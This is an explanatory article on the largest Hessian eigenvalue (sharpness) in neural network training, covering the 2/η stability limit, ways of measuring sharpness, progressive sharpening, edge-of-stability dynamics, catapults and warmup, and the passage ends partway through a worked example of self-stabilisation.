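# The top Hessian eigenvalue in neural network training: stability, flatness and the comparison of optimisers

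## Why does the top Hessian eigenvalue set the largest stable step?

To train a neural network is to search for values of its parameters, often billions of numbers, that make one number small. That number is the training loss: the gap between the network's outputs and the desired outputs, averaged over the training examples. The basic search method is gradient descent. At every step it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

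θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, or step size. Training is slow if η is too small, but if η is too large, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did and the parameters diverge. The largest stable η depends on how strongly the loss surface curves. For gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines this limit. Researchers call this eigenvalue the sharpness. They also use it to describe how flat a finished solution is, because many suspect that flat solutions do better on new data.

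### Curvature, direction by direction

The gradient is the slope of the loss L at a point, and the Hessian, H, describes how that slope changes as the parameters move. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, so a network with p parameters has a p × p Hessian.

Along the line through θ in the direction of a unit vector v, the loss has second derivative vᵀHv at θ, which is the curvature along v. Because H is symmetric, it has p perpendicular unit eigenvectors q₁, …, qₚ, with Hqᵢ = λᵢqᵢ. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature along qᵢ. The loss curves upwards in that direction if λᵢ is positive, curves downwards if it is negative, and has no curvature at θ if it is zero. The curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction has greater curvature than the top eigenvector.

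Sharpness, S, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss. It depends on the network's parameters, so it changes during training. Earlier papers used the word for various quantities, often because they were interested in performance on new data. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used it only for this eigenvalue and said they were not claiming a connection between it and such performance.

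Near any point θ₀ the loss is approximately a quadratic function of the displacement d:

L(θ₀ + d) ≈ L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₀)·d + ½dᵀHd

Gradient descent on a quadratic function is simple enough to solve exactly, and the limit on the step comes out of the solution.

### Where 2/η comes from

The simplest case has a single parameter x and the loss ½λx², with λ positive, so the minimum is at x = 0. The slope at x is λx, so one gradient descent step with step size η takes x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps x is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value.

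When ηλ is between 0 and 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. At ηλ = 1 it reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1 and 2 the multiplier is negative but smaller than one in size, so x switches sides at each step but still converges. At ηλ = 2 the multiplier is −1 and x alternates between its starting value and the opposite value. *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) places this two-step orbit between convergence and divergence. Above 2, each step takes x further from the minimum. x therefore converges only when λ < 2/η.

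The analysis changes little when there are many parameters. If we measure the displacement from the minimum along the eigenvectors of H, each coordinate evolves independently, with its own multiplier 1 − ηλᵢ. The problem splits into p one-dimensional problems that share only η. The direction with the largest curvature has the lowest multiplier, which is the first to pass −1 as η grows. If the largest eigenvalue, S, is below 2/η, so are all the others.

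Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The table gives the multipliers for four learning rates and the factor by which each displacement changes over 20 steps.

| η | 2/η | Multiplier, curvature 20 | After 20 steps | Multiplier, curvature 1 | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.012 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
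| 0.10 | 20 | −1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 38 | 0.89 | 0.097 |

Raising η from 0.09 to 0.11 makes the component along the shallow direction shrink only slightly faster, but the component along the steep direction goes from shrinking almost to zero to growing 38-fold. On its own, the shallow direction would converge at any learning rate below 2, and in one step at η = 1. The steep direction converges only below 0.1, so the learning rate must stay below that value.

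The largest eigenvalue alone therefore limits the learning rate, but how quickly gradient descent converges within that limit depends on the small eigenvalues. Even the best constant learning rate for this quadratic, 2/21 or about 0.095, leaves 13.5% of the original displacement in both directions after 20 steps. At a learning rate close to the limit, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by about 1 − 2λ/S, where S is the largest eigenvalue. For small λ, the displacement takes about S/(2λ) steps to fall to 37% of its starting value, which is about 500 steps for a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature.

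The loss can also fall for a while when the step size is above the threshold. Suppose the run at η = 0.11 starts with a displacement of 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.087 over the first ten steps, because most of it comes from the shallow direction. Then the growing oscillation in the steep direction outweighs this decrease, and the loss reaches 1.47 at step 20.

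### The general test

Many optimisers carry some memory from step to step, so one multiplier per direction no longer describes them. A more general test that covers them all treats the optimiser as an update map φ, the function that takes its current state to its next state. For gradient descent the state is just θ, and φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). A fixed point is a state θ* that the map leaves unchanged, so φ(θ*) = θ*. For gradient descent, the fixed points are the points of zero gradient, which are minima, maxima and saddle points.

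If the state is displaced from θ* by a small amount δ, the next displacement is, to first order, Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the update (the matrix of first derivatives of φ) at θ*. After t steps the displacement is Jᵗδ. The spectral radius ρ(J) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of J. Every displacement shrinks to zero if ρ(J) < 1, and almost every displacement eventually grows if ρ(J) > 1. A fixed point is linearly stable if small displacements do not grow under this linearised update, and an optimiser's stability threshold is the curvature above which the fixed point stops being linearly stable.

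Differentiating φ for gradient descent gives

J = I − ηH

with I the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of J are the multipliers 1 − ηλᵢ from before, and linear stability requires every λᵢ to lie between 0 and 2/η. The linearised update is an approximation, of course, and one may ask what it says about the real, curved problem. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the answer for a strict minimum, one where all eigenvalues of H are positive. If ρ(J) < 1, then in every neighbourhood of the minimum there is a set of starting points of positive volume from which gradient descent stays nearby and converges to it. If ρ(J) > 1, that set has volume zero, so a random start will almost surely miss it. The case ρ(J) = 1 stays open.

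Zero and negative eigenvalues need separate treatment. Along a direction of zero curvature, the multiplier is exactly 1 at every learning rate. Networks with more parameters than constraints from the data have many such directions at a perfect fit, because their best solutions form a continuous surface rather than isolated points. Moving along that surface leads to another solution that fits equally well. Here ρ(J) can never fall below 1, so Chemnitz and colleagues apply the test only to the directions that lead off the surface, and the threshold is again 2/η.

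As Cohen and colleagues note, a negative eigenvalue makes gradient descent unstable at every η, because 1 − ηλ exceeds 1 however small the step. With λ = −1 and η = 0.09, a displacement grows 5.6-fold in 20 steps. At a tenth of that learning rate, it grows sixfold in 200 steps, so lowering η only slows the departure. The optimiser moves steadily away from the fixed point, rather than jumping from side to side as it would with too long a step, and on the quadratic that direction's contribution to the loss keeps falling. Negative curvature therefore prevents the optimiser from settling at this point but doesn't limit the step size.

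### The descent lemma

Optimisation textbooks usually reach 2/η by another route, which has no fixed point in it. Suppose that the curvature in every direction is at most M all along the segment from θ to the next iterate. Then for a step d,

L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d + (M/2)‖d‖²

Put in the gradient descent step, d = −η∇L(θ), and collect terms:

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

This is the descent lemma. If η < 2/M, the bracket is positive and the loss must fall unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/M, hence the old advice to set the learning rate to one over the sharpness.

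The two derivations agree because the lemma must hold even in the worst case, where the gradient of a quadratic points along the top eigenvector. The step then moves only along that eigenvector, and at η = 2/λ it lands on the opposite side of the minimum with the same loss as before. Chemnitz and colleagues regard the linear approximation of the update map as the counterpart of the quadratic approximation of the loss, and prefer the map because it extends more easily to stochastic optimisers.

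The lemma covers a single step from any point, while the Jacobian test covers long-run behaviour near a fixed point. The lemma guarantees that the loss falls when the step size is below 2/M, but above 2/M the loss may still fall, as it did for ten steps in the example. At an ordinary point in a training run, where the gradient is not zero, sharpness above 2/η means that gradient descent would diverge if it ran on the quadratic approximation at that point. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* calls the part of parameter space where S is below 2/η the "stable region". In classical theory, training stays inside this region, but in real networks sharpness often rises to 2/η and hovers around that value.

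### Measuring sharpness without the Hessian

A language model with 150 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with more than 10¹⁶ entries, which is too many to store. But finding the top eigenvalue requires only the Hessian's products with vectors, Hv, which take little compute.

Hv is the derivative of the gradient along v, so moving the parameters a small distance r along v changes the gradient by about rHv. One can therefore estimate Hv by subtracting the gradients at the two points and dividing by r. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, pointed out that r has to be small for accuracy, but subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses precision. He instead differentiated the gradient computation, equation by equation, with respect to r at r = 0, which gives the exact product and takes about as much computation as a gradient. Modern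 software does the equivalent by taking the gradient of the number ∇L·v. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that each product takes two backward passes and memory that grows linearly with the number of parameters. For an image classifier with 23 million parameters, one product over 128 images took about five seconds on a laptop-class processor.

Power iteration uses these products to find the top eigenvector. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to unit length. Each round multiplies the component along qᵢ by λᵢ, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value soon dominates. With eigenvalues 20 and 1, five rounds multiply the ratio between the components by 3.2 million. The curvature vᵀHv along the resulting vector v is the estimate of S. If the eigenvalue of largest absolute value is negative, the method finds that one instead of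 the top eigenvalue. Adding a sufficiently large multiple of the identity to H, and subtracting that multiple from the final estimate, avoids this. Beneventano observes that gradient descent beyond its threshold is also a power iteration, with I − ηH in place of H, and this is why its oscillations line up with the directions of high curvature.

The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products. It builds an orthogonal basis for the span of v, Hv, H²v and so on, then projects H onto that basis to get a small matrix with entries only on and next to the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H, and the largest and smallest converge first. On a synthetic matrix that imitates a network's spectrum, *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) recovers the largest and smallest eigenvalues and the spike at zero within a few steps, but misses some of the large eigenvalues in between.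 At 30 steps, the shape of the bulk is also accurate. To estimate the density of eigenvalues across the rest of the spectrum, researchers run Lanczos from random vectors and combine the results.

These methods now reach language models of more than 100 billion parameters. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) returned to the difference of two gradients because it works when the parameters are spread across many processors. One Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter model took 22 seconds on eight processors. The method is still sensitive to the size of the differencing step. On a 160-million-parameter model, isolated large eigenvalues appeared clearly only for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a poor choice of step can hide the top eigenvalue.

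Sharpness is defined on the full training loss. For a language model, nobody computes it over all the data, but a sample seems to be enough. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between spectra computed from 10 million and from 100 million tokens (word fragments) of text for their 150-million-parameter model.

### What the spectrum of a network looks like

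Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tracked the full Hessian spectrum of several image classifiers through training. They first tested their method on a network of 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the eigenvalues exactly, and their estimates matched closely. In the larger networks, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. A few were large and positive, and their size depended on the architecture.

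Part of this pattern follows from writing the Hessian as the sum of two terms. The first, the Gauss–Newton term, comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. It has no negative eigenvalues, and its number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. The second comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the network's parameters, with each example's contribution scaled by the gradient of its loss with respect to the outputs. With squared error, this second term is zero when the network fits every example exactly. The Hessian then equals the Gauss–Newton term, so it has many zero eigenvalues and no negative ones, which suggests that negative eigenvalues should shrink towards zero as the fit improves.

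Negative eigenvalues become small relative to the positive ones only where the network fits the data well. Ghorbani and colleagues saw large negative eigenvalues at the start of training disappear within the first 1% of steps. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images that a network can learn perfectly, the squares of the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.025 in normalised units, against 0.179 for the positive ones. On ImageNet, a much larger set on which the loss stayed well above zero, the figures were 0.025 and 0.036. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its size exceeds a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, to exclude numerical noise near zero.

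The Hessian spectra of language models don't always fit the description of a bulk and a handful of outliers. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 Lanczos steps per matrix, which let them detect eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the top one. The spectrum often split into a long tail and a head with roughly as many eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary had tokens, 8,192. The head lay mainly in the layer that produces the output scores, and the eigenvalues in the tail fell off as a power of their rank. After they applied the optimiser Adam's rescaling of each parameter, some negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and much larger in large-batch training. Granziol and Juarev also report extremely large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open model of about 120 billion parameters, but they call their plot of the spectrum only indicative because they do not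 know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. It is therefore doubtful that negative eigenvalues are generally small in language models, as they are in image classifiers that fit their data.

When the spectrum is this lopsided, the largest stable step is far too small for fast progress along the flattest directions. In a trained classifier, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the sum of all absolute eigenvalues. If the displacements from the minimum are of similar size in all directions, about half of the remaining loss is in the directions where gradient descent is slowest. Nearly all of the gradient's length lay along the few steepest directions, and the gradient was almost perpendicular to the path towards the final solution, so following it helped little.

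They also tested directly how well the top eigenvalue predicts training speed. They trained one network twice with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs to a common mean and spread. One copy took the mean and spread from each small batch of examples, the other from the whole training set. The top eigenvalue was about the same in both throughout training, yet the copy with whole-set statistics trained much more slowly. Its spectrum had outliers far above the other eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue set about the same limit on the step size for both copies, and could not have predicted which would train faster.

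### A limit on the step, or a description of a solution

If there is only one minimum to reach, its sharpness S is fixed, and the inequality S < 2/η limits the learning rate η to values below 2/S. Chemnitz and colleagues argue that in a network with a surface of perfect solutions, it is better to treat η as fixed and read the inequality as a condition on the solution's sharpness.

They illustrate this with the loss (1 − ab)², which has two parameters, a and b. Every point with ab = 1 is a global minimum, but the curvature across that curve is 2(a² + b²), which equals 4 at a = b = 1 and grows without bound farther along the curve in either direction. At η = 0.25 the threshold 2/η is 8, so the linearly stable minima are those with a² + b² ≤ 4. In a run they plot for this kind of problem, gradient descent starts beside an unstable stretch of the curve, moves away from it, and converges to a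 point on a stable stretch.

The stability condition does not imply that a flatter solution, meaning one with lower S, is a better one. The threshold depends on the optimiser and its learning rate, while flatness is a property of the loss at a point, whichever method found it. For example, a solution with S = 50 is unstable for gradient descent at η = 0.05, where the threshold is 40, and stable at η = 0.03, where it is about 67. The solution is equally flat in both cases and makes the same predictions on new data.

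## What does sharpness do while a network trains?

In a typical network, the sharpness S climbs during training until it reaches 2/η, then stays close to that value while the loss keeps falling. Stability only requires S to be below 2/η, but most runs don't end far below it.

### Early sightings

In 2018, while studying which of a network's many perfect solutions an optimiser can reach, Wu, Ma and E noticed that the solutions found by ordinary gradient descent had a sharpness of about 2/η. Stability alone does not explain why the sharpness should be so close to 2/η. Their stability analysis does explain an experiment described in a review, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020). Gradient descent had almost finished training a network on small pictures of clothing when the experimenters switched to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates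 the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The parameters left the minimum they had been approaching, which was unstable for SGD, and converged to a different one.

In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues followed sharpness through the early phase of SGD and found that it rose to a peak, which was lower for larger learning rates and smaller batches. A short dip typically comes before the rise, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026). When Jastrzębski's group removed the part of each step along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, sharpness rose further than usual, so movement along that eigenvector had been holding it down. In 2020 they conjectured that SGD keeps raising the sharpness for as long as it is stable. If every step uses the whole data set, their condition for stability is S ≤ 2/η, but they ran no experiments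 with this kind of training.

### The 2021 experiments

Cohen and colleagues studied sharpness during training using full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. Any irregularity in the loss therefore had to come from the step size, not from random batches. For their main task, they trained eleven networks to fit 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, with several kinds of activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input). They trained each network once with squared error and once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

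For each network, they first approximated gradient flow, the path that gradient descent follows in the limit of infinitely small steps, to find how far sharpness would rise if the step size did not limit it. They then picked learning rates η that spaced 2/η evenly between the initial and peak sharpness, and trained to 99% accuracy.

In one of their networks, which had two hidden layers of 200 units, S stayed below the threshold of 600 for the whole run at η = 2/600 and, after a brief dip, rose almost continuously. They called this rise progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01, S reached the threshold of 200 partway through, and the parameters began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as on a quadratic. For about 200 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss. Then the loss spiked, but the run did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability,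 in which S stayed at or slightly above 200 and the loss kept falling over long stretches, although it often rose from one step to the next.

The quadratic approximation does not predict how training behaves once S reaches the threshold. At several points in a run, Cohen and colleagues replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation and continued training. The two loss curves almost coincided before S reached the threshold, but afterwards the quadratic version quickly diverged.

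They also cut the learning rate during training, from η = 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, after the run had reached the edge. S began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached the new threshold. The earlier plateau had therefore depended on the step size, and the network could have become sharper all along.

Until sharpness reaches 2/η, the learning rate η often affects only the speed of training. If we plot sharpness against the number of steps times η, the curves for different learning rates coincide until each reaches its own 2/η. For such networks, we can predict which learning rates will reach the edge from the peak sharpness along gradient flow. But a small Transformer (the architecture behind language models) and a 20-layer linear network left the gradient flow path earlier, though sharpness still rose to 2/η in both.

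Sharpness rose far more in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10 than in the small networks. The table gives their sharpness along gradient flow and the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy at the largest stable learning rate and at a larger one. For two of the networks, gradient flow was too slow to compute to the end.

| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness | Accuracy reached | Steps at largest stable η | Steps at a larger η |
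|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation | 6.4 | 2,228 | 99% | 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2,462 | 37% | 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet | 1.07 | 761 | 43% | 26,923 | 99 (η = 2) |

Staying below the edge would make training between 28 and 272 times slower, so these networks reach it at any practical learning rate. The old advice to set η to one over the sharpness also did badly. When Cohen and colleagues recomputed η = 1/S during training, the small network trained more slowly than with η fixed at one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate soon became unstable.

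Sharpness rose only a little in shallow or very wide networks and on small or easy data sets. In networks trained with both batch normalisation and squared error, it sometimes started high, dropped steeply and never climbed back.

### Why cross-entropy ends differently

With squared error, S stays near the threshold until the end of training, but with cross-entropy it usually drops once most training examples are correct. The difference comes from the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian, which weights each example by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. For squared error that weight is always 1. For cross-entropy with two classes it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Late in training, gradient descent can lower the loss just by scaling up the last layer, which pushes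 p towards 1 and the example weights towards 0.

Cohen and colleagues checked this by computing the same matrix without the weights. Its top eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training, even as S fell. A late fall in sharpness under cross-entropy is therefore not evidence that the network's outputs have become less sensitive to its parameters.

The same weights can also increase sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves this for a very small classifier with a learning rate of at least 0.9 and suitable starting values. As training moves examples closer to the boundary between the classes, where p(1 − p) is largest, S rises at every step until it passes 2/η.

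### Starting above the threshold

A run can also begin with S already above 2/η. On the quadratic approximation it would diverge, but real networks often recover. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that the loss shoots up for a short time, the curvature drops below 2/η, and training then converges. They called this the catapult effect and solved it in a model with two weight vectors, u and v, each with n entries, where n is the width of the network. The output is f = u·v/√n, the target is 0 and the loss is f²/2. Let λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which is the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term and equals the sharpness once f = 0. One step of gradient descent then gives, exactly,

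fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

While f² is much smaller than n, λ hardly changes and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ, as on a quadratic. If ηλ is above 2, f grows. Once f² is comparable to n, the second equation takes effect. Its last factor is negative when ηλ is below 4, so λ falls until f can shrink again. Here is a run with n = 1,000, η = 1.5 and a threshold 2/η of 1.33:

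| Step | f | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −7.8 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

The loss then goes to zero and λ settles at about 0.12, far below the threshold. If ηλ starts above 4, λ grows along with f and training diverges. The largest usable learning rate in this model is therefore 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of λ. This is twice the classical limit. For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative inputs with zero, Lewkowycz and colleagues measured a limit of about 12/λ₀. The growth phase lasts a number of steps proportional to log n, so in practical networks it ends within about the first hundred steps.

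*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how progressive sharpening brings S back up to 2/η after a catapult lowers it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of very small catapults.

### What warmup does

Most training runs begin with warmup, in which the learning rate η rises from near zero to its target over the first steps. The catapult suggests that warmup helps by bringing the sharpness S down gradually. If η starts far above 2/S, the loss may grow too fast for S to fall in time. A gradual increase triggers smaller instabilities, each of which lowers S enough for the next increase.

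Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, tested warmup on fully connected networks, ResNets and Transformers. By far its largest benefit was allowing the network to tolerate a higher target learning rate. At a fixed target, a longer warmup added little. In one example the target was 32/S₀, where S₀ is the initial sharpness. This was sixteen times the initial stability threshold of 2/S₀. With 64 steps of warmup, training became unstable within the first ten steps, but sharpness then dropped abruptly and the run recovered. Without warmup, sharpness did not fall and training failed.

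How much warmup helps depends on where the network starts. Networks with large initial outputs, such as ResNets with the standard initialisation, tend to lose sharpness early on without any instability, and a slow warmup gives them time to do so. Networks with small initial outputs, including standard Transformers with normalisation layers, start in flat regions where S tends to rise. As the learning rate increases, S reaches the falling threshold and stays close to it for the rest of the warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli expect such networks to gain less from warmup, since they are already flat. They also point out that steps spent far below the threshold are wasted. A quick search for the learning rate at which the loss first jumps gives an estimate of the initial threshold, and warmup can start from that learning rate. In some cases this removed the need for warmup. They found much the same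 for the Adam optimiser when they replaced S with the preconditioned sharpness, which accounts for Adam's rescaling of each parameter.

More recent measurements also show that the learning rate determines whether a run ends sharper than it began. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three small CIFAR-10 networks with large batches and ten optimisers, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. When the learning rate was high enough, S settled below its initial value and they saw no progressive sharpening. Warmup thus helps prevent divergence early in a run, but the target learning rate has more influence on final sharpness.

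### How exact is the rule?

The 2021 paper reports that S hovers "right at, or just above" 2/η. In its experiments, S exceeded 2/η by a tiny amount for squared error and by somewhat more for cross-entropy, for reasons that were unclear. In some ReLU networks, S levelled off a little below 2/η, perhaps because the loss of these networks has kinks, so its second derivatives describe it less well.

A more recent test found larger gaps. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of 200 tanh units on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using cross-entropy and plain full-batch gradient descent. They used five learning rates from 0.02 to 0.2, spaced by a constant factor. For each run, they measured ηS/2, which should be 1 at the threshold, and took its median between the first time it rose above 0.75 and the last time it fell below 0.75. The final column of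 the table gives these medians converted back into sharpness.

| η | 2/η | Median of ηS/2 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 100 | 0.904 | 90 |
| 0.036 | 56 | 1.130 | 64 |
| 0.063 | 32 | 1.246 | 39 |
| 0.112 | 18 | 1.478 | 26 |
| 0.200 | 10 | 1.624 | 16 |

So a tenfold increase in η lowered the sharpness by a factor of 5.6, not 10. The lowest median may be below 1 only because the measuring period includes the end of the climb, but the steady increase across the other four runs is hard to attribute to the choice of period. The same authors' study of large-batch training reports that final sharpness follows 2/η closely, but it plots learning rates across seven powers of ten, where a factor of 1.6 would hardly show. The rule predicts the scale of S well, to within a factor of two in a network where sharpness could have gone much higher, but S does not equal 2/η exactly.

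Lee and Lee attribute the excess to the direction of the steps. The descent lemma becomes an exact equation if κ, a weighted average of the curvature between the two points in the direction of the step, replaces the upper bound on the curvature:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = −η‖∇L(θₜ)‖²(1 − ηκ/2)

The loss rises only if κ is above 2/η, and κ is smaller than S when the gradient does not point along the top eigenvector. Across their runs, the median of ηS/2 was 1.124 and the median of ηκ/2 was 0.983. This explains how the loss can fall while S is above 2/η. It doesn't explain why S stays there, because on a quadratic the oscillation along the top eigenvector grows whenever S exceeds 2/η, whatever the rest of the step does. By the formula, a value of ηκ/2 close to 1 means only that the loss changed little compared with η times the squared gradient, which is to be expected when a run mostly bounces from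 side to side.

Having several eigenvalues at the edge at once could also raise the top one. When Cohen and colleagues tracked the six largest, each rose and then levelled off. With squared error, all six ended just above 2/η, while with cross-entropy some of the smaller ones stopped below it. In a talk given in May, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) said that several eigenvalues are often unstable together and that the dynamics are then chaotic. If six eigenvalues fluctuated independently and each spent half its time above 2/η, the largest would be above it 98% of the time. But the fluctuations would have to be large to produce a median of 1.6, and Lee and Lee did not report the other eigenvalues.

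Delay may also contribute. S keeps rising after it crosses the threshold because the oscillation that eventually lowers it starts out very small. In the 2021 example, more than 200 steps passed between the crossing and the first spike in the loss. Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributes to the excess.

### Why does sharpness rise at all?

According to Cohen, the feedback that holds S near 2/η needs no special property of neural networks, whereas progressive sharpening is "the signature property" of deep learning. In the limit of small steps, S changes at the rate −∇L·∇S, so it rises whenever moving in the direction that reduces the loss also increases sharpness. This only restates the question, because it doesn't explain why the two gradients should be related.

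The two-parameter loss (1 − ab)² reproduces the early dip in sharpness, the long rise, and the difference that Kalra and Barkeshli found between small and large initial outputs. It also suggests why they occur. The output ab has slope b with respect to a and slope a with respect to b, so making the output larger also makes it more sensitive to both parameters. If training starts at a = b = 0.1 and takes very small steps, sharpness falls from 1.98 to 1 by the time ab reaches 0.5, then rises to 4 at the minimum. The dip occurs because part of the initial curvature is proportional to the error, which shrinks as the fit improves. If training starts instead at a = b = 2, where the output is too large, sharpness falls from 22 to 4.

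Deep networks also multiply weights from successive layers, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpening grew stronger as they went from one hidden layer to four. It also grew stronger with more training data, and weakened as they widened the network from 32 to 1,024 units. The effect of width agrees with theory, because under a suitable scaling each weight in an infinitely wide network moves so little that the Hessian stays constant. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that under SGD, sharpening is stronger with larger batches and weaker with higher learning rates.

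Before the edge of stability, the choice of optimiser seems to have little effect on sharpness. When Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rates for the total weight that each form of momentum gives to past gradients, the sharpness curves of their ten optimisers almost coincided until they neared their thresholds, though the curve differed between architectures. At the lowest learning rates S only fell, probably because those runs never got past the early dip. Every run had 200,000 steps, which at η = 10⁻⁷ amounts to a training time (steps multiplied by η) of just 0.02 for plain SGD.

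There are proofs that sharpness rises in simplified models. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) links sharpness to the size of the weights in one layer of a two-layer linear network, and proves that S rises for almost all of training until the loss is small. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists later results of this kind, including a proof for models whose output is quadratic in the parameters, and an analysis of a two-layer linear network that covers the early fall, the rise and the edge together. It also connects sharpening with feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the data to suit the task.

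These models show that sharpening can follow from the way layers multiply, but they are much simpler than the networks that sharpen most. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* argues that most existing theory is local, because it describes how S regulates itself near 2/η but not why training gets there from an arbitrary start. Cohen and colleagues could not have predicted that the sharpness of a VGG would climb from 6 to more than 2,000 without training it.

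## Why does training survive at the threshold?

Networks spend thousands of steps with the sharpness S near 2/η without diverging, although the linear analysis predicts divergence once S passes that threshold. The analysis approximates the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is the same everywhere, so S cannot change however far the parameters swing. In a real network S depends on the parameters, and large swings push them towards regions where S is lower.

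### The third-order term

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived this push by expanding the loss to third order. Suppose the parameters bounce around a centre θ̄, so that successive iterates lie at θ̄ + xu and θ̄ − xu, where u is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The gradient at one of these points is

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the gradient at the centre, which produces the usual descent. The second points along u and changes sign with x, so it causes the bouncing and nearly cancels over two steps. The third depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the centre and accumulates. It moves the parameters by −½ηx²∇S at each step, which is gradient descent on the sharpness.

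The gradient of S appears because the third derivatives give the rate at which the curvature uᵀHu changes as the centre moves. At θ̄, this curvature equals S, and the two have the same gradient as long as the top eigenvalue is unique. This is because u is the direction of greatest curvature, so rotating it slightly doesn't change the curvature to first order. The effect also makes sense geometrically. The average loss at the two ends of the bounce is about L(θ̄) + ½Sx², so for a given x, moving to a wider part of the valley lowers the average loss.

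Now let y = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness at the centre, and let α = −∇L·∇S, which is positive during progressive sharpening. In the simplest case, where ∇L and ∇S lie in directions of zero curvature, the two quantities evolve as

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½‖∇S‖²xₜ²)

The first equation uses the earlier multiplier 1 − ηS, with S = 2/η + y. In the second equation, progressive sharpening raises S by ηα per step and the oscillation lowers it. High sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation reduces the sharpness. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilisation and note that it has the same form as a classical predator-prey model. The two effects balance at y = 0 and x² = 2α/‖∇S‖².

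### One cycle in numbers

Gradient descent on the two-parameter loss

L(x, v) = ½(100 + 10v)x² − 2.5v

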